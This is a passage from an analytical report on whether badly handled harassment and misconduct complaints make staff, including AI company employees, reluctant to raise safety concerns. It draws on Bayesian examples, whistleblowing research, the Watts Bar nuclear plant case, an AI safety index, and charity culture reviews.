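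Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her organization punishes people who report misconduct. A woman on another team then files a complaint against her team lead. Four months later, the woman has left and the lead still works there. The engineer knows nothing else about the case. She thinks this outcome has a 60 percent chance if the organization does punish people who report misconduct, and a 20 percent chance if it is fair, since the woman might have found a better job or the investigator might have found too little evidence.

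Imagine 100 organizations like hers, each with one such complaint. Twenty of them punish reporters, and 12 of those 20 produce this outcome. The other 80 are fair, and 16 of them produce it too. That makes 28 organizations in which the complainant left and the accused stayed, 12 of which punish reporters:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

The engineer should still think her organization is probably fair, but her suspicion that it punishes people who report has more than doubled. If punishing organizations retaliate against half of the people who report and fair ones never do, her estimate of the risk to herself rises from 10 percent before the case to about 21 percent after it. Even if she still sees a 50 percent chance of being heard, the expected value of reporting her manager drops from +2 to about −1.4. She keeps quiet because of a case she knows only from the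 outside, in which the organization may have done nothing wrong.

The engineer's conclusion depends heavily on how often she thinks a fair organization would produce the same outcome. If she put that at 50 percent instead of 20, her suspicion would rise only from 20 to 23 percent. Two colleagues can agree on the known facts of a case and still disagree about what to conclude about their employer, because one of them thinks complainants often leave for ordinary reasons. A second, unrelated case with the same outcome would raise the engineer's suspicion from 43 to 69 percent. Hearing the first story again from three different people should not change it at all, although in a small office it probably would.

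Interviews confirm that people learn from others' cases, but not how much. Some of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had learned to stay silent from their own experience, and others from what they saw and heard around them. A woman in financial services knew that when someone else had raised the same issue, the boss had replied, "you got what you deserved." She decided that speaking up would get her nowhere and only make her look bad. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 believed that their colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

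The clearest example concerns a misconduct claim and comes from *Beyond the Individual* (Rao and Tootell, 2026), which reports interviews with seven New Zealand midwives who had all been bullied at work. One, who had been in the profession for less than five years, had not lodged and lost a complaint herself, but after watching how her workplace dealt with another person's case, she concluded, "I'm not safe here. I could never complain".

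### What confidentiality hides

In the engineer's example, 80 percent of the cases in a fair organization end in some other way. The accused might get a formal warning, or the complainant might move to a supervisor she prefers, and both of them stay. If the engineer learned that a case had ended like that, her suspicion should fall from 20 percent to about 11:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 11%

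If a staff member's original estimates were right and she hears how every case ends, the alarming and reassuring news balance out on average. Confidentiality mostly removes the reassuring news. Colleagues may never learn of a complaint that ended in a private warning to a team lead, but everyone notices when a complainant leaves, and her friends know why. Staff at a fair organization will therefore hear disproportionately about cases that ended badly. They can reason carefully about each one and still come to distrust the organization more than it deserves, because they don't know how many cases they have missed.

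To colleagues who know about a complaint, a private final warning looks the same as no action. An apparent lack of consequences therefore tells them very little, but people seem to conclude a lot from it. Rao and Tootell found that midwives took complaints that seemed contained, or that investigators had not substantiated, as a sign that the organization tolerated the behavior. One midwife described an incident that her workplace treated as if it had never happened, with the words "This will be our little secret." Another had joined a complaint from her whole unit, which she said management "quashed". Rao and Tootell did not interview any managers and could not check these accounts, so some of the accused may have received penalties that the midwives never heard about.

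Confidentiality also helps organizations that do nothing, because they can describe their inaction as discretion and nobody outside the process can contradict them. But it can keep a complainant from being labeled a troublemaker, and it can protect an accused person's reputation when an investigator could not establish the claim. Leaving out names gives little protection in an organization of ten people, where anyone who reads that "a manager received a warning" can work out who it was.

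### When acting on a report exposes the reporter

An organization can also reveal who spoke by how it responds. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) with a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who knows whether he is. In an AI company these might be the head of research, a team lead and the team lead's assistant. The head of research can't verify the assistant's report. The team lead never sees the report, but he does see whether an investigation follows, and he can credibly threaten to retaliate against the assistant if one does.

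Suppose the head of research investigates whenever the assistant reports something, and never otherwise. Any investigation then proves that the assistant talked, which makes the team lead's threat as effective as it can be. The assistant stays silent, so the team lead never has to carry it out. The head of research hears no complaints, but she would be wrong to take that as a sign of good conduct, because successful intimidation also produces no complaints.

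To get honest reports, the key condition is that the organization doesn't tie its investigations too closely to them. It must sometimes investigate when nobody has reported anything, and sometimes hold back when somebody has. Suppose it investigates 60 percent of the time after a report and 30 percent of the time without one. Speaking then raises the assistant's risk of triggering the team lead's threat by 30 percentage points. If the organization investigated after every report and never otherwise, speaking would raise that risk from zero to certainty. The team lead must therefore threaten something worse to keep the assistant quiet. He must also carry out the threat when an investigation starts without a report, even though the assistant obeyed him, or the threat stops being credible. Some survey methods similarly add random noise to protect people who answer sensitive questions.

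This protection can also discourage reporting. An assistant who reports the team lead and then sees no investigation will probably decide that reporting is useless, as will any colleagues who know about the report. A policy of holding back makes retaliation less likely but also makes being heard less likely, and the engineer weighs both when deciding whether to speak. Routine checks that don't depend on any report, such as a yearly confidential interview with everyone on every team, partly avoid this problem because they add scrutiny without ignoring anyone.

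The model suits witnesses better than victims. A person accused of harassment needs to know what he allegedly did, and to whom, to have a fair chance to respond. Once he knows that, no amount of randomness can hide who complained.

Many organizations wait for several complaints before acting, so no single report decides the outcome. One of the New Zealand midwives described a labor ward coordinator who made midwives cry and had "a huge file of complaints against her". Managers kept her on because she was good at the job, and dismissed her only after enough people had complained. Rao and Tootell present the case as an exception to the general pattern of inaction. It shows that complaints can work, but that many people may have to take the risk of complaining first.

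Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, give a theoretical reason to worry about this approach. In their model, witnesses risk retaliation, and the decision-maker adds up accusations to judge whether someone committed at least one unspecified offense. If the punishment is severe, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and offenses become frequent. This happens partly because an offender has reason to limit how many people he mistreats, so someone he does mistreat will suspect that her accusation would stand alone. Both papers are mathematical theory, and neither measures how often real managers or witnesses behave this way.

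### Evidence from people who watched

*Violence Against Women at Work* (Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how a case of mistreatment affects a workplace. The researchers linked every Finnish police report from 2006 to 2019 to employment records and found more than 4,600 cases in which the attacker and victim worked at the same site. They compared each affected workplace with a similar one without an incident, over the five years before and after. When a man had attacked a woman, the share of women at the workplace fell by more than 2 percentage points in the next five years. It still fell when the researchers left out the victim and the attacker. They found no significant change after men attacked men, or after an employee attacked someone from outside the workplace.

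This does not clearly show that women saw what had happened and left. The share of women among people leaving rose, but not by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.148), while the share of women among new hires fell significantly (p = 0.003). Perhaps women heard about the attack and stopped applying, or employers became less willing to hire women. Adams-Prassl and colleagues could not observe applications, so they checked whether the workplaces hired fewer former colleagues of their existing staff, as they might if employees were warning people away. They found no change, even among former colleagues of female employees, but such hires were too rare for a strong test.

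The share of women seems to fall less when the attacker faces consequences. The decline occurred only in workplaces with relatively few women among the top fifth of earners, which Adams-Prassl and colleagues call male-managed. In these workplaces, the share of women fell by almost 6 percentage points within five years, from about 24 percent. Attackers were more likely to lose their jobs in female-managed workplaces, and across all the workplaces the share of women fell less where the attacker became unemployed. Adams-Prassl and colleagues treat this last result as suggestive, because workplaces that get rid of attackers may differ in other ways. But one would expect this result if staff judge an employer by what they see happen to the accused.

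The study also gives some idea of how common the engineer's scenario is. After attacks by men on women, the victims' employment fell by 9.1 percentage points and the attackers' by 7.1, a difference small enough to be chance. When the attacker was a manager, the victim's employment fell by a further 7 points, and he was 6 points less likely to end up unemployed than an attacker who was not a manager. So when an employee sees a powerful person keep his job while his accuser disappears, that fits the national pattern.

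These cases involved the police, and most were more serious than the typical complaint to human resources. They included negligent injuries and threats as well as assaults. Adams-Prassl and colleagues could not verify the reports or see how the employer had handled each case.

A survey of employees at an American public university comes closer to the second premise, because it covered the handling of complaints. In *Beyond targets*, Miner-Rubino and Cortina (2007) surveyed 871 women and 831 men. Employees who had seen hostility toward women, or who thought the university was lax about sexual harassment, reported lower well-being, and people with lower well-being were more withdrawn from the organization. This held for both men and women, even after Miner-Rubino and Cortina accounted for how the employees had themselves been treated and for a general tendency toward negative feelings. The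 results are therefore less likely to reflect only people who were victims themselves or who see everything negatively.

However, all the answers came from the same survey, so it is unclear what caused what. The Psychologist pointed out that hostility toward women might be more likely where staff are already unhappy. *Trajectories of depletion following witnessing incivility toward women* partly addresses this problem by surveying 324 employees in several waves. Witnessing rudeness toward women was indirectly linked to a greater likelihood of wanting to quit six weeks later. But rudeness is very different from a mishandled complaint, and the study did not examine how employers responded to it.

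Observers can learn different things from the same case. *Am I Next?* (2023) found that, after an incident of mistreatment, women and people of the same gender as the target perceived more injustice at work than other observers did. That is reasonable if they think they are more likely to be treated the same way. The Irish survey has similar examples, including a foreign doctor who had been told that Irish people protect each other and that anyone who reported a problem would become a "laughing-stock". If leaders ask only people like themselves whether staff feel safe reporting misconduct, they may get honest answers that don't reflect how other staff feel.

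### Leaving and staying silent

The Finnish and American figures cover people leaving, joining or withdrawing from a workplace, but the argument about AI safety is about people staying silent. These are different because an employee might tell the board exactly why she is resigning, or stay for ten years without raising a concern.

Staff who stay silent may also be considering leaving. Of the 227 Irish doctors who would not raise concerns about their working conditions, 181 mentioned thinking of leaving Ireland or medicine. Creese and colleagues draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who described leaving and speaking up as alternative responses to a failing organization. If complaining is risky and unlikely to help, and a hospital abroad offers better conditions, leaving is the sensible choice.

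Sometimes the same circumstances keep a person from either complaining or leaving. Doctors from outside Europe told Creese and colleagues that they had to renew their contracts and work permits every six months and so could not risk seeming difficult. An AI researcher whose visa depends on her employer is in much the same position. She may be the least likely to complain and also the least likely to appear in statistics on departures. Someone who already has another job lined up has less to fear from her current manager, unless she needs a reference from him or will meet him again in the same small field.

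Departures can also reduce dissent without making anyone more afraid. If the people most willing to object leave first, the remaining staff will raise fewer problems even if none of them has changed their mind about speaking up. A staff survey taken afterward might find little fear, and leaders could easily mistake that for evidence that the organization handled the original complaint well.

The direct evidence on silence comes from small or self-selected groups. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees were all business students who had volunteered. Only a fifth of the doctors whom Creese and colleagues invited took part, and they answered a hypothetical question about their own working conditions. Rao and Tootell advertised for people who had experienced bullying, so they were unlikely to hear from midwives who had watched a complaint go well and felt encouraged. These studies make it credible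 that staff learn to stay silent from other people's cases, but none compared employees who had seen a claim handled badly with similar employees who had seen one handled well. An organization with several offices could make a rough version of that comparison by regularly asking all its staff whether they would report misconduct, and checking whether the answers changed more in an office where a case had just become known. The same survey could ask separately about safety concerns.

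## Whether mishandled conduct complaints also silence safety concerns

The argument's third premise is that staff who see a misconduct claim handled badly come to expect that a safety concern would be handled badly too. Almost no one has tested this premise directly, which makes it the weakest of the four, and the argument fails without it.

### How far a belief might spread

After seeing a complainant leave and the accused man stay, the engineer in the earlier example raised her estimate of the chance that her employer punishes people who report misconduct from 20 to 43 percent. What she now expects for a safety concern depends on how closely she thinks the two are connected. Suppose she thinks an organization that punishes conduct complaints has an 80 percent chance of punishing a safety report, and any other organization has a 10 percent chance. Before the case, she would have put the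 risk of reporting a safety concern at:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

After it, she puts the risk at:

0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.1 ≈ 40%

Two colleagues could learn of the same case, become as suspicious as the engineer about how conduct complaints are handled, and still have different expectations about how safety concerns would be handled. The table compares the engineer, in the first row, with a colleague who sees a weaker connection between the two and another who sees none.

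| Risk for a safety report if the organization punishes conduct complaints | Risk if it does not | Expected risk before the case | Expected risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 24% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Likewise, if the engineer learns of a case that ended well for everyone, and her suspicion falls to 11 percent, the risk she expects from making a safety report drops from 24 to about 18 percent.

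A higher risk of retaliation silences some concerns but not others. Suppose, as before, that she would lose 30 if she were retaliated against and has a 50 percent chance of being heard. At a 24 percent risk, she reports any concern where being heard is worth more than 14.4 to her (0.24 × 30 / 0.5). At 40 percent, it must be worth more than 24. She still reports an obvious emergency worth 100. But if she notices a possible flaw that would be worth 100 to fix, and thinks there is only a 20 percent chance it is real, being heard is worth 20 to her. She would have reported it before the case, but now she doesn't. Early signs of a catastrophe are often this uncertain, so staff who would surely report an obvious catastrophe may still not report the early signs of one.

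### Whether enforcing the rules encourages reporting

Some survey research suggests that people are more willing to report problems when their employer enforces its own rules. Kaptein (2009), in *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, surveyed 5,065 US employees of organizations with at least 200 staff. They said whether they would respond to wrongdoing at work by confronting the person, telling a manager, calling an ethics hotline, telling an outsider or doing nothing. They also rated eight features of their organization's culture. One, which Kaptein calls sanctionability, is the belief that the organization punishes unethical behavior, rewards ethical behavior and learns from wrongdoing.

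Sanctionability was the strongest predictor in the model for three of the five responses. Employees who rated it higher were more willing to tell a manager (a standardized coefficient of 0.22) or call a hotline (0.19), and less inclined to do nothing (−0.19). These effects are modest. Employees whose rating was one standard deviation higher scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on willingness to tell a manager. Earlier American research similarly found that employees who saw their company follow through on its ethics program were more willing to report problems.

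Kaptein's survey can't show whether trust in the handling of harassment complaints affects safety reporting, however, because participants weren't asked about different kinds of wrongdoing separately. They read a list of 37 kinds and then answered for wrongdoing in general, so someone who would report a safety violation but never a bullying manager had to give one answer for both.

The features of culture are also hard to tell apart. Ratings of sanctionability correlated at 0.80 with ratings of how openly people could discuss ethical problems, and at 0.78 with ratings of whether immediate managers followed the rules themselves. Employees may form one overall impression of their employer, which would make carry-over more likely, or good managers may do all of these things well. This overlap makes it hard to interpret the results for transparency, meaning how visible wrongdoing and its consequences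 are inside the organization. Employees who rated transparency higher were less inclined to do nothing (a correlation of −0.17), but more inclined to do nothing once Kaptein held the other features constant (a coefficient of 0.15). The second figure is not a good enough reason for an organization to become more secretive.

The survey also measured intentions, which are easier to state than to act on. In it, 81 percent of employees said they were inclined to tell their manager about wrongdoing.

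### Different kinds of wrongdoing

Staff don't treat all reports alike, so mishandling conduct complaints doesn't necessarily silence safety concerns. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004) analyzed a survey of employees at a large military base. Employees who witnessed sexual harassment, mismanagement or unspecified breaches of the law reported it significantly more often than those who witnessed stealing, waste, discrimination or safety problems. The extent of retaliation also varied with the type of wrongdoing.

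This is some evidence against a single, general willingness to report. An employee at the base who saw a harassment complaint go badly might have thought, perhaps correctly, that safety reports worked differently. But the types of wrongdoing do not divide neatly into conduct and safety. Sexual harassment and discrimination, which the same human resources office often handles, are in different groups, and safety problems are in the same group as stealing.

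Different reporting rates for harassment and safety problems don't show that the two are independent. If 60 percent of witnesses report harassment and 40 percent report safety problems, a badly handled case could lower both rates by a quarter, to 45 and 30 percent, and witnesses would still report harassment more often. Testing whether one affects the other requires tracking whether one rate changes after something affects the other, which a single survey cannot do.

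One finding fits better with the idea that mishandled conduct complaints also silence safety concerns. People's reasons for staying silent varied with the type of wrongdoing, but the main reason overall was a belief that nothing could be done. Someone who believes this about the whole organization has no reason to expect safety concerns to be treated differently.

Later research only partly confirmed the 2004 results. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants that focused on financial fraud, also found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether people reported it, but found no relation between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation. If retaliation depends more on the employer than on the subject of the report, staff have good reason to use their employer's response to one kind of report to predict its response to another. But findings about accountants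 who report different kinds of fraud may not apply to engineers who report a harasser or an unsafe model.

### The nuclear industry's "chilled" workplaces

U.S. nuclear regulators have for decades treated workers' reluctance to speak up as a safety problem. In a 1996 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that if workers believe a colleague suffered retaliation for raising a concern, they may not raise their own, and that such reluctance is "detrimental to nuclear safety". The policy treats the perception of retaliation as a hazard even if no retaliation took place.

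The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) calls for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns with their managers or the Commission without fear of retaliation. The Commission expects this of every company it licenses, but no regulation requires it. The guidance says that willingness to report also depends on whether the company resolves concerns effectively, so it addresses employees who stay silent because they think reporting is useless as well as those who fear retaliation.

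However, the doctrine is mainly about safety reports. The Commission's rules protect workers from retaliation for activities related to nuclear law, such as reporting a possible violation or refusing to take part in one. A complaint about a supervisor's sexual messages would not normally count. The doctrine therefore assumes that one worker's treatment affects another's willingness to speak, which is the argument's second premise, but not that the treatment of a harassment complaint affects safety reports.

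The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee, owned by the public power company Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), comes closer to a case of carry-over. In March 2016, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told TVA in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* that operators at the plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, because they feared retaliation and thought managers were not addressing their concerns. The Commission uses "chilled work environment" for reluctance to speak up across a group or a whole site, and "chilling effect" when it involves one person or a few. It had found no serious safety violations at Watts Bar, so the case does not show that silence led to an accident.

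The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) contains a much fuller account by consultants who reviewed more than 400 interviews and concluded that managers had harassed, intimidated and retaliated against staff. According to one interview, a manager would sit and glare at workers, and said, "It's my intention to get you to the breaking point". A maintenance employee said he constantly feared for his job because a member of the leadership team kept threatening to fire everyone. Other incidents directly concerned safety decisions. At a planning meeting for a 2015 shutdown, an executive reportedly announced that operators would lose their "pocket veto" and have to follow the schedule.

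The same leadership at Watts Bar thus subjected workers to ordinary bullying and pressured them not to object on safety grounds. That pressure could have silenced them even without the bullying. The case is good evidence that the two problems can occur together, but it doesn't show that bullying, or poor handling of complaints about it, caused the silence about safety.

The plant also had an Employee Concerns Program, which was supposed to be independent of line managers. Many staff also distrusted this program and the system for recording and fixing technical problems. When an internal team investigating the causes of the chilled environment tried to interview some instrument workers, one replied, "Don't you get it? We're not going to talk to you." Another turned his badge around so that nobody could identify him as having refused.

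TVA disputed parts of this account. In its early analyses, it blamed poor communication and mistaken perceptions of retaliation, and described the problem as limited to the Operations Department. It later questioned the consultants' methods and called their information dated. But it also told the Inspector General that it accepted there was a chilled work environment and acknowledged "management's role in creating the condition". TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* reaffirmed its commitment to a healthy safety culture. In autumn 2016, the Commission reported some improvement in the original problem but found substantial weaknesses in other units across the site.

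Workers who would not talk to managers still went to the regulator. The Commission received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, the most for any plant in the country. Another TVA plant had the second most, with 18. Sixteen of the 34 came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had put many of its corrective measures in place. The TVA Office of the Inspector General read this as a sign that staff still distrusted internal channels. Publicity around the case may also have made people more aware that they could contact the Commission.

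The dispute went on for years. According to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*, the regulator issued TVA an order with an extensive list of corrective actions after mediation in June 2017, and was still discussing progress at a public meeting in October 2018.

### Concentrated power and separate channels

Watts Bar fits the rival explanation that a single cause, such as leaders who dislike criticism, produces both mishandled complaints and ignored safety warnings. But this explanation overlaps with carry-over, because the engineer's inference makes sense only if she thinks something connects the two kinds of report. The most obvious connection is that the same people decide both.

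In a ten-person nonprofit, the founder may decide what happens to a harassment complaint, whose contract to renew and whether to publish an embarrassing test result. Someone who sees the founder punish a complainant learns something about how the founder would treat a safety objection. The 80 and 10 percent in the example might be about right for such a nonprofit. In a company with thousands of employees, a human resources officer in one division may have mishandled a complaint that the head of safety never heard about. An employee who knows this should expect a much weaker connection, perhaps none, between how that complaint was handled and how a safety objection would be.

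This reasoning also suggests that carry-over, if it exists, should be strongest among people who know the leaders least. A researcher who has argued with the head of safety every week for three years already knows how he reacts to bad news, so news of a mishandled complaint in another department should hardly change her expectations. A new hire knows much less about him, so the same news could change his expectations a great deal.

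Some companies have separate channels for conduct complaints and safety concerns, so mishandling the former might be less likely to silence the latter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a public policy at Anthropic for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. Meta has a public harassment policy and is developing a separate protocol for AI risks, which will send reports to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for concerns about catastrophic risks and to send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

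Other companies use the same hotline for workplace grievances and reports of possible misconduct. The Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice* (2013) surveyed people who had used such hotlines. It argues that resolving grievances fairly can strengthen loyalty to the company and that an ineffective system can weaken it. If an AI company runs its hotline this way, an engineer with a safety concern has to take it to the same office that handled her colleague's complaint badly.

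Separate reporting channels work only if staff believe they are separate. The Employee Concerns Program at Watts Bar had its own staff and procedures, but workers still saw it as part of the management they feared. An AI company should expect little benefit from renaming its safety channel if the same executive can overrule both the safety and conduct processes.

### An index that assumes carry-over

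The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes a regular index that grades AI companies on safety. One indicator, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", covers whether employees can raise safety-relevant concerns without fear and with confidence that the company will address them. However, some of the evidence the institute lists under this indicator concerns harassment or other personal misconduct.

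The Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 evidence sheet includes two such cases. In 2021, a woman at Alibaba publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the index, the company had ignored her internal complaint. Alibaba fired the manager and later fired her too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. A vice president who had resigned over the case sued her for defamation and denied ignoring her complaint. In the other case, a former Google Cloud director alleges in a lawsuit that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's repeated misconduct, including frequent intoxication at work. Google had not responded to a request for comment.

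The July 2026 edition keeps both cases and adds more. In one of the new cases, a sales employee at Google in the UK said the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager who had made sexual remarks to clients. Google had dismissed the manager for gross misconduct but denied any retaliation, and a tribunal judge rejected all three of her claims. The index still lists the case and reports that outcome.

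Using these cases to judge whether staff can raise safety concerns assumes that mishandled conduct complaints also discourage people from raising safety concerns, even in other parts of the company and years later. The two Google complaints came from cloud computing and sales staff, but the index lists them under Google DeepMind, whose researchers build the models. The Alibaba case is five years old. The Future of Life Institute recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, which reduces the problem of outdated cases but doesn't eliminate it.

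Readers cannot tell how much these cases affected the grades, because seven reviewers gave each company a single grade for governance and accountability, which also covers its legal structure and written policies, and chose their own weights. Alibaba Cloud received a D− and Google DeepMind a C−. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F, although the index found no public record of retaliation or whistleblowing at any of them, so the reviewers did not treat the lack of a record as a sign of a healthy culture. The index would be more useful for studying whether mishandled conduct complaints also silence safety concerns if it listed conduct cases and safety cases separately.

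The index also describes better evidence than lawsuits and news reports. Its standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but the index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. All nine scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work, including how often people suffer retaliation and whether those who report are satisfied. A zero may just mean that the Institute found no information, so some companies may collect these figures privately.

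### Asking the staff

At least two groups have set out to survey people who work on AI. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey approved by an ethics board at Coventry University, and plans to publish a report. The survey covers awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels available. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, which studies how research teams reason together, is surveying junior staff at AI safety organizations such as METR and Redwood Research to learn whether they hold back questions and criticism in front of prestigious colleagues. Both announcements are calls for participants and contain no results.

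Neither survey tests for carry-over. AIWI does not intend to compare companies, and participants need not name their employer, so its data might not link how a company handles complaints to its staff's willingness to speak up. The Institute for Classical Dialogue's survey concerns the fear of looking naive, which could keep people silent even at an organization that handles every complaint well. Still, if AIWI's participants mention harassment cases unprompted when they describe barriers to raising safety concerns, that would be the first direct sign of carry-over among AI staff.

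Trust is a problem for any such survey. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false participants. This may be harmless, for example if AIWI only checks how long people take to answer. But the apparent contradiction could deter the people whose views matter most, who, like the instrument workers at Watts Bar, look for reasons not to answer.

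### A study that could separate the explanations

A good test would start before a complaint was mishandled. Researchers could survey staff at several AI organizations every three months, using anonymous codes to link each person's answers over time. The survey would ask separately how likely the person was to report harassment, to raise a safety concern with a manager, and to take that concern further if the manager dismissed it. It would also ask what they expected to happen in each case. If news of a badly handled complaint then spread through part of an organization, researchers could test the competing explanations by comparing people who had heard about it with people under the same leaders who had not.

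| Explanation | People who heard about the case | People under the same leaders who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Become less willing to raise safety concerns | Do not change |
| Hostile leaders, with no learning from the case | Do not change, though willingness was already low | Do not change, though willingness was already low |
| Outspoken people leaving | Do not change individually, but the group average falls as people leave | Change little, unless people leave there too |
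| Conduct and safety are separate | Become less willing to report harassment only | Do not change |

People who hear about a case may differ from those who don't; they might be friends of the complainant, for example, or more suspicious to begin with. The earlier surveys would help account for this, but a randomized experiment would do so better. Researchers could ask staff to read about an invented company and vary three details at random: whether it handled a harassment complaint well or badly, whether its head of safety had ever delayed a launch on a junior colleague's advice, and whether the same office received both kinds of report. Participants would say whether they would raise a safety concern there.

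Participants would be randomly assigned a version to read, so an existing dislike of their own leaders could not explain a difference between the groups. If the harassment case had an effect only when one office handled everything, separate channels would look like a real safeguard. If the effect disappeared once participants knew that the head of safety listened to junior staff, carry-over would seem to depend on not knowing what leaders are like. Some participants should read about an unrelated failure, such as a botched round of layoffs, to check whether any bad news about a company has the same effect.

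Neither method shows what people do when they find a real problem. Counting safety reports would not show this either, because the number of reports also depends on the number of problems. Kaptein cites research which found that construction companies with a poor safety climate reported about as many injuries as other companies, because they had more injuries but also hid more of them. Researchers would need to start with known problems. For example, after an outside evaluator finds a serious flaw in a model, researchers could confidentially ask staff whether they had already noticed it and, if so, whether they had told anyone.

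The study would need many participants. Suppose 70 percent of staff would normally raise a safety concern. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 350 people who had heard about a case and 350 who had not. Detecting a fall of 16 points would take about 140 in each group. Most AI safety nonprofits employ far fewer people than that, so researchers would have to pool answers across organizations, which would also make it harder for a manager to guess who had said what.

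## What safeguarding and culture reviews found in other sectors

After a misconduct scandal, an organization or its regulator often asks an outsider to find out what went wrong. The outsider can read case files and question both sides, which was not possible in the surveys described so far. The British charities Save the Children UK and Oxfam GB, the BBC, and London's Metropolitan Police have all been reviewed this way. At all four, reviewers found staff who had kept quiet about misconduct. They found much less evidence on whether staff also kept quiet about other problems, partly because most reviewers did not look for it.

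Several of these reviews concern safeguarding, a British term that originally meant protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. INEQE Group's *Oxfam GB Independent Safeguarding Review* (2018) uses the charity regulator's wider definition, in which safeguarding means taking reasonable steps to ensure that nobody who has contact with an organization comes to harm because of it. This definition covers employees as well as the public.

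At an aid charity, misconduct can itself endanger the public. A relief worker who abuses a child breaks the rules of conduct and causes the kind of harm the charity exists to prevent. At an AI company, a harassment complaint is usually unrelated to a concern about a model. If aid workers stayed silent about abuse, that is only indirect evidence that mishandled harassment complaints would stop AI researchers from raising concerns about their models.

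### An informal apology at Save the Children UK

In January 2012, a woman at Save the Children UK told human resources that the chief executive had behaved inappropriately toward her and had continued after she objected. The *Statement of the Results of an Inquiry* (2020) by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, describes how the charity responded. Human resources told her she could make a formal or an informal complaint, and she chose the informal one because she wanted the behavior to stop. The chair of the charity's board of trustees spoke to the chief executive, who wrote her an apology. Nobody told most of the other trustees at the time. Someone drafted a warning letter, but the Commission could not find a final copy, and the chief executive said he never received one. He accepted some of the allegations and disputed others.

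Two more women complained about the chief executive in March 2015. He apologized to them at a meeting with human resources and the vice chair, and the charity took no further action. The full board did not find out until August. That month, the charity also received a complaint about its director of policy and advocacy. It handled this one much better, quickly convening a disciplinary panel that included outside lawyers. The director resigned before the hearing, saying that people had spread "exaggerated versions" of the complaints. Also in August, the woman who had complained about the chief executive in 2012 learned that the charity had again settled similar allegations with only an apology. She complained again, and the trustees hired the law firm Lewis Silkin to review how the charity had treated all three women.

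Lewis Silkin found that the charity had broken its own policies by not investigating the chief executive properly. Human resources had wrongly believed that an informal complaint ruled out disciplinary action, but the charity could have opened a case itself, whatever the women preferred. The firm added that a proper process might conceivably have reached the same result. Without one, there was no disciplinary finding on record, so the charity could have told a future employer little. The organization that hired the chief executive in 2016 later said it had not known about any of the complaints.

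The law firm also surveyed staff, and 405 (about 37 percent) replied. Some feared a reprimand or some other disadvantage if they reported bad behavior. Others didn't know what, if anything, had come of earlier reports by staff. The new chair then withheld the written report on culture from most of the board because he feared leaks. The trustees heard an oral briefing instead, and the next chief executive started the job without a full copy.

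In 2018, the ethics consultant Suzanne Shale reviewed the charity's culture again. According to HR Magazine, 28 percent of the 700 staff who responded, or about 200 people, said they had experienced harassment or discrimination there in the past three years. News reports put the figure at almost one in five of all staff, which is correct only if nobody who skipped the survey had any such experience. Between 2016 and mid-2018, the charity recorded 18 complaints of bullying or sexual harassment, roughly one for every 11 people who described harassment or discrimination in the survey. The periods and categories don't match exactly, and some people may have settled the matter with a manager, but the gap is consistent with Shale's conclusion that some staff were not reporting what happened to them. In the same survey, 91 percent took pride in their work, so harassment can go unreported even where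 most staff are strongly committed to their jobs.

The Charity Commission warns that if a charity seems to tolerate even low-level bad behavior, people may become unwilling to raise concerns, and more serious harm can follow, including in the charity's work. This comes close to saying that tolerating misconduct also discourages staff from speaking up about the work, but the Commission offers it as a general lesson for the sector. Its inquiry covered only the treatment of staff, so it did not examine whether anyone had kept quiet about a failing aid program, for example. It did find evidence that the wider workforce lacked confidence that the charity it investigated would take concerns seriously.

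Save the Children UK accepted the findings in *Save the Children accepts Charity Commission report and apologises*. Shale, the original reviewer, had already returned in 2019 at the charity's request to check its progress. Civil Society's *Save the Children publishes progress report on workplace culture reform* (2019) quotes her describing the charity as "open, honest and humble" about its limitations. In 2018, a former employee quoted in BBC News' *Save the Children review details harassment of staff* said that "not a lot has changed" in the charity's leadership since 2015.

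### Oxfam GB after Haiti

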